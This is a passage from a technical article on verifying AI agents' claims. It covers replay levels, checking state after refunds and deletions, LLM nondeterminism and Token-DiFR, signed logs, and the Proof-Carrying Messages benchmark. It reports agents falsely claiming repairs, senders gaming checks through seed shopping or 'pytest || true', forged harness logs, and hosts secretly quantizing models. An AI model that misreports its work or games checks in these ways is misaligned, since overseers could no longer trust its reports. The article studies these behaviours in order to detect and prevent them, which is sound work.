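Comparing rows as a set can miss differences when the records have no identifiers. Two separate $75 refunds may look like one repeated row, and a strict set keeps only one of them. The receiver should also compare how often each row occurs.

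The strictest level is still useful for finding hidden inputs. The web page *reproducible agent trajectory* presents a short program that re-runs a coding agent's commands and requires every byte of the output to match. A mismatch can show that a command depended on installed packages, the network, other files or a random seed. This is too strict a test of honesty, because a test command that prints its running time will usually produce a mismatch.

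### Equal decisions reached by different paths

Comparing only the final decision is the most lenient check, and it can miss many differences in how the agent reached that decision. Khatchadourian gave agents invented financial cases and ran each case several times. In one task, the agent investigated a data error and chose whether to repair it, quarantine the record or escalate the matter to a person. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, worked through 50 such cases three times each. Its three decisions agreed in 84% of the cases, but it used the same set of tools every time in 56% and used them in the same order in only 26%.

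Some of these differences are harmless, such as doing two independent lookups in the opposite order, but others are not. In a case about a negative trade price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for escalating to a person in only one. Comparing only the decisions would not show whether anybody had been alerted.

The reverse also happened in three cases from a second task, about suspicious transactions. The model GPT-OSS 20B made the same sequence of tool calls in every run, but the recorded decisions differed. The software entered a default decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's own, which could have created some of the disagreements and some of the agreements.

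Newer models show a similar pattern. For Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran 100 cases three times in July 2026. Each case's score is the share of runs that gave the most common result, so with three runs it can't fall below 33%.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
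| Names, order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The bottom row somewhat exaggerates the differences because it counts every change of wording. In one case, Sonnet 5 worded its reason for escalating differently in each of three runs, but the evidence it found also differed. One run searched for earlier fixes with a term that found nothing, while the other two used a term that found a summary of 50 earlier cases. All three runs called the same tools in the same order and reached the same decision.

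Agreement between records also can't show that they are complete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted the first tool call from each. The records still agreed perfectly, because they all lacked the same call. They agreed even after he deleted every call. Checking for tools that the task required exposed the deletions in half of the records. Comparing the records with a second log, which the software wrote as each call finished, exposed the deletions in all of them.

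To check the claim "the average is 84", the receiver can compare the value and ignore the steps that produced it. If an agent reports that it checked the sanctions list before dismissing an alert, the receiver has to compare the calls and their inputs, because another agent could dismiss the same alert without checking anything.

### Seven assertions behind one word

A developer who advertises "deterministic replay" may mean any of these levels or something else. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, distinguishes seven claims that people make with the word "replay". The paper is about agent software that logs every event and works out its current state by applying those events in order.

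| Assertion | What has to match | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file | Both copies of the log have the same digest |
| Trace | The events and their order | Both logs contain the query, the response and the message, in that order |
| Projection | The state worked out from the events | Both copies give "refunds paused" |
| Path | The model calls, tool calls and actions | Both agents query the payments and then take the mean |
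| Decision | The conclusion | Both agents decide to pause refunds |
| Execution | The code can run again on recorded results, without live calls | The code calculates 84 from the stored response |
| Environment | The outside world and the log | The payment system has really stopped paying refunds |

None of these guarantees all the others. For example, two logs can be byte-for-byte identical while the payment system keeps paying refunds because the command to stop never reached it.

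Nakajima then checked what 5,540 public logs could support. A common use of such logs is to copy one up to a certain event and start a new run from there, so the analysis considered every possible place to cut each log, 317,296 in all. It asked three questions about each cut:

| Question | Yes | With conditions | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the software work out the state at this point? | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
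| Can a new run continue from here? | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| Is the world as it would be if the later events had never happened? | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

The software could always work out the state. Continuing was unsafe at about 11% of the cuts. These all came after a request to a language model but before any response, so the copied log doesn't show whether the model did the work. At another 38%, a new run could continue only if the software used the recorded model responses instead of repeating the calls. The remaining cuts were safe because they all came before the first request to a model.

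In the logs used to answer the third question, the outside effects were model calls, which Nakajima treated as irreversible because they cost money. The 45% of cuts that failed therefore don't show how often real agents leave behind payments or deleted files. All the logs came from ActiveGraph, software that Nakajima had described in an earlier paper, and the analysis applied rules to the logs without continuing the runs.

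Still, the danger exists in widely used tools. Nakajima cites the documentation of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. When a developer restarts an agent from a saved point, LangGraph skips the earlier steps and runs the later ones again, including calls to outside services. If one of those later steps pays a refund, the agent can pay it twice.

### What playback can and cannot test

Playback avoids this problem by never contacting the outside service. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that works this way. A proxy, a program placed between the agent and the network, records every request and response. Later, agrepl reruns the agent's program without network access and answers each request from the recording. Mudasiru measured a fidelity of 1.0, the maximum, across 250 playbacks and a 98.3% reduction in median time per step.

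That fidelity score measures how well playback reproduces the recording, not whether the recorded answers were right. In the words of agrepl's documentation, "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." Suppose a faulty payment service returned four refunds and omitted the one for $150. The agent's program would calculate a mean of $67.50. The record would be consistent, and every playback would give the same wrong figure.

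Because agrepl runs the agent's own code again, it can still expose an altered result, much as ECT does. This works only if ordinary code did the calculation. If a language model added up the refunds and got the total wrong, agrepl will return the model's recorded mistake.

A recorded response can also misrepresent a system's current state. As *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out, playing back a success message does not recreate the object that the original call created. If a developer plays back the first half of a run, including the message "refund created", and then runs the second half live on a test system, a later step that looks up the refund will fail because the test system never created it.

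### Actions that nobody should repeat

A receiver can't confirm a payment by paying again or an email by sending it again. Repeating a deletion returns an error because the file is already gone, and that error makes an honest sender look dishonest. If someone has since saved a new file under the same name, the receiver deletes the new file.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect on the world as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is an example. Repeating such an operation is safer, but Nakajima points out that the second response may still contain a different time or receipt number. The receiver would then see a mismatch even though nothing was wrong.

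In most cases the receiver should inspect the resulting state instead of repeating the action. For a refund, it can check in the payment system that order 512 has exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right customer. For a deletion, it can look for the file. To check whether a deletion script removed the right records, it can run the script on an isolated copy of the earlier data and compare the result with the current state.

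A check should confirm that a result is complete as well as that it exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that exists but lacks required fields because the operation stopped halfway. Because some systems take time to show a change, the paper's check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and after "unknown" the software waits and checks again. These results correspond to "confirmed", "contradicted" and "undecided". A receiver that doesn't allow for "undecided" may accuse a sender of inventing a refund that appears a few seconds later.

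The state can also change back. In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in computer systems, a hidden process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. Separate checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. A receiver should therefore repeat the check after a delay if anything could undo the change.

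Inspecting the state can show the receiver that someone paid the refund, but not necessarily that the sender did. More checks of this kind don't remove that limit. Many decisions don't depend on who paid. When one does, the receiver needs a record that links the payment to the sender.

### Checking before trying again

The same check protects an agent that doesn't know whether its own action worked. If an agent requests a refund and the connection fails before a response arrives, the payment system may or may not have paid. Even an error message doesn't settle this, because the system may have completed part of the work before it failed.

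Mansoor and colleagues tested how much it helps to check before retrying. An agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model had two tasks in a simulated office. One was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced lost responses, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. At the highest fault level, 35% of actions were subject to a lost response.

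One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. In the other, software first checked whether the action had already worked and allowed one retry only if it had not. Each version ran 25 times on each task at each fault level, 300 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have done only once.

| Task | Faults | Immediate retry | Check first |
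|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

With many faults, checking first also raised the success rate for activating customers from 64% to 100%. For invoices, both versions succeeded in at least 96% of runs at every fault level. With immediate retries and many faults, the agent nearly always ended with a correct invoice but repeated some action in three quarters of the runs. A receiver that inspects only the final invoice would miss the repetition, so it should also count how often the action occurred.

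The evidence for a reduction in repeated actions is convincing, but the size of the reduction is less certain. With 25 runs per setting, it was statistically significant in four of the six rows. The researchers had also told the weaker version not to check anything, which made it easy to outperform. In a smaller comparison at the medium fault level, actions were repeated in about 20% of runs when the agent checked but never retried, and in 28% when it checked and then retried. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking, and each retry adds another chance of a fault.

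The better version also used idempotency keys, which are labels attached to requests. A server that supports them carries out requests with the same label only once. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. This keeps an agent's own retries from repeating an action, but it wouldn't prevent a second refund if a receiver re-ran the sender's refund. The receiver has a different identity, so its request would have a different key and the server would treat it as new.

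### Choosing a check

Which check to use depends mainly on whether the operation changes anything and whether its inputs still exist. If the receiver can't carry out any of the checks below, its verdict should be "undecided".

| Situation | Check | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operation only reads data, and the data hasn't changed: the mean of a fixed file | Re-run it | Whether this was the right file and the right operation |
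| The operation only reads data, and the data has changed: March refunds in a live database | Re-run it on a snapshot or on the database as it stood at the time of the query; also run it on live data if the decision concerns the present | Whether the snapshot left something out |
| The operation changed something that the receiver can inspect: a refund, a deleted file, a new software version | Inspect the resulting state, count the effects and look again later if the change could be undone | Who or what caused the change |
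| The inputs have gone, or the action left nothing that the receiver can inspect: a web page that has since changed, an email to an outsider | Rely on a record, preferably one that another party wrote and signed | Whether the record was true when its author wrote it |

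## Re-running a language model's output

A receiver can safely repeat a call to a language model, because the call costs money but normally changes nothing else. However, the second answer may differ from the first even if the sender was honest. Suppose the sender reports that "model M classified this contract as high risk", but the receiver gives the same model the same contract and instructions and gets "moderate risk". If the operation were averaging five refunds, a different result on the same data would contradict the claim. With a language model, the receiver would also have to know whether honest runs differ this much.

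### Why the same prompt can give different text

A model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a short, ordinary program called the sampler uses the scores to pick one. The sampler usually picks at random but favours tokens with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The sender can make this step repeatable by recording the random seed or by setting the temperature to 0. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding.

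Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same text, because the scores themselves can change slightly. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. An example in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from 2025, uses three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

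In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ at the available precision, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A model calculates each score by adding up long lists of numbers, and the processors that run it (GPUs) divide each list among many cores. The order of the additions changes mainly because a server handles several customers' requests together, as a batch, and its software divides the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which neither agent can normally see. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that differences in when the cores finish, a common explanation, do not change the order when a typical model writes text. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

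Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that changing the number of requests in the batch generally altered the scores, but changing the text of the other requests never did. The type of GPU, the software version and the way several GPUs share the work can also affect the result. So can processing a long prompt in pieces or reusing stored work from an earlier prompt, both of which a server may do (*Vosti*, 2026).

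### How far greedy answers drift apart

Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two random runs would match less than 8% of the time. A receiver that required identical text would reject most honest claims about what the model produced.

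One changed token usually changes the rest of the text, because the model bases each token on those before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most differed again almost immediately.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects accuracy. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. Across the 12 set-ups, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about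 9,200 tokens. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 points.

Those results used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost vanished, but they take up more memory. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

The texts diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another. A model that answers directly with a one-word risk label will therefore usually give the same label when re-run, unless the contract is a borderline case. The label is less stable if the model first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

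### Checking each token with Token-DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, present a method called Token-DiFR that can check a text without requiring it to repeat exactly. The receiver needs a reference model, which is a copy of model M that it runs itself or otherwise trusts. The check works as follows:

1. The two agents agree on the model, its number format, the sampling settings and the random seed.
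2. The sender runs the model and passes on the prompt and the resulting text.
3. The receiver feeds both into the reference model, which calculates the scores for every position in one pass.
4. The receiver uses the seed to recreate the sampler's random numbers and works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position.
5. It measures how far the sender's token falls below that one.
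6. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In step 3, the reference model always continues from the sender's text, so one different token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This step is also fast, because a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

Many samplers make their random choice by adding a random number, called Gumbel noise, to each token's score and picking the highest total. The noise follows a distribution for which each token wins with exactly the probability that the model gives it. For temperature *T*, the total for a token is

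total = logit + *T* × noise

and the gap in step 5 is the highest total minus the total of the sender's token.

Suppose the next token in the answer is the risk level and the temperature is 1. The reference model gives these values:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| high | 1.98 | 0.31 | 2.29 |

The reference picks "moderate". On the sender's server, a rounding difference raises the logit of "high" by 0.02, so its total becomes 2.31 and the sampler picks "high". The receiver measures a gap of 2.30 − 2.29 = 0.01, which rounding can easily cause. The sender truthfully reported its model's answer, even though the reference picks a different label.

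Now suppose the sender reported "low", for which the reference total is 1.90. The gap is 0.40, so rounding would have to shift the scores 20 times as much as before. This is suspicious, but how suspicious depends on the equipment. In tests with the model Llama 3.1 8B, only about one honest token in a thousand had a gap above 0.12. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on a different type of GPU from the reference, about one honest token in a hundred had a gap above 0.61. The receiver should therefore set its threshold using honest runs on the kinds of equipment it accepts.

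Some samplers also exclude unlikely tokens altogether. If the sender's text contains a token that the reference would exclude, the gap is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues cap every gap so that one such token can't determine the average by itself.

### What Token-DiFR detects and what it needs

An honest sender can be wrong about which model it used. Many agents rent models from hosting companies, and a host can save money by quantizing a model (storing its numbers with fewer bits), which changes some of the answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Token-DiFR could tell honest set-ups from altered ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B as AUC, the probability that a set of tokens from the altered set-up looks more suspicious than a set from the honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

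| Tokens checked | Model quantized to 4 bits | Only its working memory quantized, to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. That figure slightly overstates its performance for a receiver that must avoid false accusations. If the threshold may flag at most 1% of honest sets, the corresponding score is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 only at 1,000. A small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest set-ups included different GPUs, which made honest results vary more. When the sender and the reference used the same equipment, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

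The method needs this many tokens because an altered model usually picks the same tokens as the reference model. The 4-bit model did so about 93% of the time. The receiver can therefore learn almost nothing from the single word "high" about whether a host quantized the model, but can instead check any reasoning that came with the label, or a few hundred labels from the same sender. One token can still be enough to detect an invented label if it scores far enough below the token the reference model would choose.

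Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The server has to save these values as it generates the text. The values show that model M processed the text, but not that M wrote it. A dishonest sender could write "high risk" itself, run those words through the model and send the resulting values.

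To check an output with Token-DiFR, the receiver needs the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the sampler's code and the seed. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so anyone can spot-check a host that serves a public model by sending it greedy requests. But a dishonest host could run the proper model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two hosts' results were consistent with what they advertised, while the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three had wrapped each request in an older template with older standing instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. The template is an undeclared input, and a receiver that doesn't know about it may blame the sender or the model for the difference.

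### Making the text repeat exactly

A service can remove small differences between runs instead of tolerating them. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe one that does this by fixing the GPU type, drivers, software and order of additions. They ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs and computed a digest of the prompt, scores and tokens for each run. The digests matched across all 10,000 runs. When honest runs match exactly, the receiver needs no threshold, and a single honest re-run exposes any change.

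When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 GPU with an older A100, none of the runs matched, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. The digest covers the scores, so it changes even if every word is the same. A receiver with a different GPU could compare only the text, but it would again have to allow for an occasional changed token.

Re-running an output also requires controlling for batch size. Thinking Machines did this by replacing the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order for every batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But the replacements are slower, and if one request in a batch needs them, every request in that batch has to use them.

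LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, avoids slowing the other requests. It works in three steps:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recalculates these tokens with a fixed number of tokens per pass, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first difference, takes the recalculated token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

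For example, the fast run may produce "high because of" where the recalculation gives "high due". The server keeps "high", replaces "because of" with "due" and continues. In the worst of eight test workloads, it had to redo about 11% of the tokens. The server does this check on its own output to make the text repeatable. The check doesn't replace the receiver's re-run.

| Method | Measured cost | Main conditions |
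|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions (Thinking Machines) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests | Same GPU type and software |
| The same idea in SGLang, a widely used serving program (Gond and colleagues) | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second | Same GPU type and software |
| EigenAI (Alves and colleagues) | About 1.8% more time | Same GPU type, drivers and software; memory that corrects its own errors |
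| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | About 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 needs exact text; SGLang lost 56% in that test | No reuse of stored work between prompts |

The figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Gond and colleagues measured LLM-42's speed on only one small model. The EigenAI row includes a condition about memory because some early runs failed to match when memory was faulty.

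Newer work reduces the need for identical hardware. Cankaya showed that ordinary serving software already gives repeatable results if the operator records the GPU type, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Usually only the batch size changes while the server is running, so the operator needs to record just one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates GPU rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of the model Qwen3-4B, its results matched those of four types of GPU bit for bit.

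Some quantized models use routines that aren't repeatable even when the settings are recorded, because the cores add numbers in the order they finish. An agent that rents its model also can't supply the batch sizes unless the host discloses them.

Developers can instead make different GPUs add numbers in the same order. Verde, a system for settling disputes over such calculations, does this. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports getting identical results on three types of GPU for matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work. With the standard routines, results at 11 of the 12 batch sizes tested differed from the result for a single request.

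A host could also supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly, so the receiver wouldn't need to re-run it. Generating such proofs is still far too slow for routine labels. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), producing one answer from Llama-2-70B with its proof took about 13.9 hours, after 5.4 hours of preparation.

### What a match shows

An exact match shows that the stated model produced this text from the stated prompt and settings. Token-DiFR gives strong statistical evidence of this if the text is long enough. Neither shows that the contract is high risk. If model M misreads a clause, a faithful re-run repeats the mistake. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to rate it low risk and the model follows that instruction, the re-run also gives "low risk".

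A sender can also get the label it wants without falsifying anything. Suppose model M labels this contract "high" in 10% of runs. If the sender tries 20 seeds, the chance that at least one gives "high" is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The sender can then report that seed, and every check will confirm the claim. The receiver can prevent this by choosing the seed itself or asking for greedy decoding. The receiver should also write the prompt, because a prompt that describes every penalty clause as a serious danger will produce more "high" labels, all of which will pass a re-run.

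The label also doesn't show how close the decision was. In the example above, the logits were 2.00 for "moderate" and 1.98 for "high". Considering only these two labels, the model gives "moderate" a probability of 50.5% and "high" 49.5%. If the receiver has the weights, it can calculate these probabilities and compare them within a small tolerance. The probabilities are more informative than either label, and a rounding difference barely changes them. When the result is this close, the receiver might send the contract to a person instead of disputing the label.

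### When the model is closed or withdrawn

The receiver can't run any of these checks if the company that owns the model keeps its weights private, because only the company, or someone it gives access to, can run a reference copy. The receiver can send the same prompt to the company's service several times, but this gives weaker evidence.

Suppose the receiver asks the model 20 times and gets "moderate" 14 times and "high" six times. The sender's "high" is then plausible, but the sender could also have made it up. If "high" never appears in 20 answers, the claim looks doubtful, but the model could still give that label in up to about 14% of runs (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If all 20 answers are "high", the receiver knows what the service usually answers now, but not whether the sender ran the model, since the sender could have guessed the likely label. Repeated answers can also share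 the same error.

Alves and colleagues similarly object that accepting the majority answer from several copies of a model limits the probability of error but can miss rare, deliberate changes. Comparing the general pattern of answers is weaker than comparing tokens, even when the weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues tested a check based on the average probability the reference model assigns to the sender's tokens. They evaded it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

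A company may also update a model without changing its name, so the receiver should ask for a fixed version where the company offers one. Once the company withdraws that version, outsiders can't repeat the call. Running the prompt on its successor is a different operation, so a different label from the new model doesn't contradict a claim about the old one. The receiver can avoid this problem with an open model by keeping the weights and the software that ran them. If a closed model has been withdrawn, the receiver has to answer "undecided" unless the company recorded the original output when the model produced it.

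## Signed records for events that cannot be re-run

Records made at the time can also settle claims about events other than a model's output. "Alice approved this refund", "I contacted the shop's server" and "the tests passed yesterday" all describe past events. The receiver can ask Alice again, contact the server itself or run the tests today, but each of these is a new event. To check the original event, the receiver needs a record made when it happened. That record adds little if the agent making the claim wrote it.

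### Who should write the record

The software that runs an agent, often called its harness, usually keeps a log of the agent's messages and tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Adding a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before, reveals later changes to the log but not entries that were false when written. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false logs in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half, and the chain verified every time.

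Careful reading helps only a little in detecting altered logs. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original versions to language models. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals.

Harnesses also lose information when nobody is trying to hide it. The widely used harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar problem, its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

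To address this, the researchers kept a second log that the harness couldn't write to. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and every process that the harness started. Using rules fixed before the runs, they compared the two logs and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a harder trial, the harness reported a failing test to the model as passing, so the same false result appeared in both its own log and the recorded traffic. The second log still exposed all 11 of these false results because it also included each process's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure.

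A receiver in another organisation can rely on the second log only if the sender's operator doesn't control it. The same condition applies to the adapter in Evidence-Carrying Termination.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), lets an agent support a message with signed records of events that cannot be re-run. The agent must submit every tool call to a service called the signer, which allows or blocks the call and logs the decision. The signer holds all the keys. The agent can ask the signer to sign a message but can't read the keys or write to the log. An operator can enforce these limits by running the signer on another machine or under another user account.

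The log is append-only, so the signer adds records at the end and never changes earlier ones. Receivers can check this efficiently because the log is a Merkle tree. The signer computes a digest of each record, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any record would change the root. The signer then signs the root and the number of records together to make a checkpoint.

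To prove that a record is in the log, the agent sends the record, the checkpoint and the other digests the receiver needs to recalculate the root, which are called an inclusion proof. The proof contains at most four digests for a log of nine records and at most 20 for a log of a million, so the receiver doesn't need to see the rest of the log.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, not that the record is true. An agent could run a failing test, report a pass to the signer and get a valid proof for that report. PCM therefore separates self-reported results, which never prove a claim, from attested ones. A result is attested if a separate program, the executor, ran the command and reported the outcome. The signer labels each result by which program delivered it, so the agent can't mark its own report as attested.

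PCM has four types of claim:

| Claim | What proves it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A test command passed | The executor ran exactly this command, and it exited successfully | The agent's own report |
| A person approved a call | The call, the signer's question about it and the person's answer | The answer alone |
| The agent reached a server | A network monitor saw a connection, or the executor fetched a page from the server | An attempt to connect |
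| The agent wrote certain contents to a file | The executor wrote contents with this digest to this location | A record that doesn't give the file's full location |

The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. These roughly match "confirmed", "undecided" and "contradicted", except that "failed" also covers badly formed claims and claims whose evidence contains no matching record. A failed claim therefore doesn't always mean that the event never happened.

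The receiver then judges the message as a whole. It rejects the message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven part as the sender's unverified statement. It accepts the message outright only if everything the request needs is proven.

### One refund, from approval to acceptance

Suppose agent A wants agent B to refund $120 on order 81. In Ghosh's worked example, the request goes through these steps:

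1. A asks the signer for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 during the next hour. The signer's policy requires a person to decide, so it logs the call, asks Alice and logs the question.
2. Alice approves these exact terms. The signer confirms that she is entitled to approve them and is not approving a request from her own agent, and then logs her answer.
3. The signer issues a grant, a signed statement of what A may request.
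4. A writes its message, which contains the refund request, the grant and the claim that Alice approved it. As evidence, A attaches the three log records from steps 1 and 2 with their inclusion proofs.
5. The signer confirms that A is writing in its own name, adds the time and a random number, and signs the whole message.
6. B checks the signature with a public key that it already trusts. It also checks that the message is recent, that it is addressed to B and that B hasn't seen its random number before.
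7. B compares the request with the grant. The order number matches, $120 is below $200 and the hour has not passed.
8. B checks the inclusion proofs and confirms that the three records belong together and led to this grant. The claim is proven, and B accepts the message.

If A asks for $500 instead, B rejects the message at step 7. If A adds that the refund tests passed but attaches no evidence, the verdict becomes "accept-unproven". Changing a single character in a record's digest leads to rejection.

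The approval needs three records because agents choose the names of their own calls. Under an early draft of PCM, an agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it and present her answer as approval of a refund. Linking the answer to the call prevents this. A later test showed that Alice's approval of a $5 refund could also support a request for $50, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request in the message.

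The random number stops anyone from resending the same message to get a second refund, but A can still write a new message asking for another $120. The grant would allow this request too, because it limits the size of each request but doesn't track the total. B should therefore keep its own count of refunds on order 81, or the terms that Alice approves can include a unique request number, which B accepts only once.

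### Commands that succeed regardless

The claim "the tests passed" can be misleading even if the record behind it is accurate. Suppose the sender ran the command "pytest || true". Pytest runs the tests of Python software and exits successfully if they pass. The two bars tell the shell to run the second command if the first fails, and "true" does nothing and always succeeds. The whole line therefore exits successfully whether or not the tests pass.

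An honest executor would record a success, and a receiver that re-ran the command would get one too, but neither result supports the claim. PCM marks the claim as failed based on the command alone, even if the sender attaches no evidence. Otherwise, a sender could get the milder result "unproven" by leaving the evidence out.

"pytest; true" and "pytest &" have the same flaw, and there are many less obvious ways to hide it. Ghosh first tried to detect them by splitting each command with a standard Python tool. The tool parsed some commands differently from the shell, so a hidden "|| true" could get through. PCM now accepts only commands that are made of plain words and begin with one of 42 known test commands. This also excludes some harmless commands, such as "CI=1 pytest", but the sender can usually rewrite them.

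Even a permitted command may test nothing. For example, "go test -run NONE" succeeds without running any tests, and an agent may be able to write a settings file that skips the important ones. The receiver should decide in advance which exact commands it accepts, just as it should specify which statistic it wants when it asks for an average.

### The PCM benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on the 926 messages mentioned at the start, of which 712 were false. The other 214 consisted of 83 ordinary honest messages, 60 honest messages stripped of their evidence, 36 true claims backed only by the agent's own report, and 35 true messages with unusual spellings of addresses, numbers or file names.

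PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as "accept-unproven" and accepted 10, or 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). All ten cited real events that were later undone. In five, the tests had passed but failed after the code changed. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version.

Before the first run, Ghosh had set four hypotheses, and PCM met two of them:

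| Hypothesis | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|
| PCM accepts no false message | It accepted 10 of 712 | No |
| It proves at least 99% of honest claims that have attested evidence | It proved 76 of 78 (97.4%) | No |
| It leaves every claim backed only by the agent's own report unproven | 72 of 72 | Yes |
| Two separately written checkers agree on every message | 926 of 926 | Yes |

The two honest claims that failed were that the agent had reached a server. It had, but the server replied that the page didn't exist. The executor logged this as an error, and PCM rejected both messages. Another 12 honest messages ended as "accept-unproven" because the sender hadn't asked for a check that the approval covered the request. PCM accepted the remaining 69 of the 83 ordinary honest messages outright.

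The same false messages fared much better against models of existing protocols:

| Protocol | What the receiver checks | False messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with signed agent cards | The signed description of the sending agent | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the addressee | 702 (98.6%) |
| RFC 9421 with a check for resent copies | The signature on a web request | 682 (95.8%) |
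| SCITT receipts | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 (77.2%) |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | A signed permission to buy | 509 (71.5%) |
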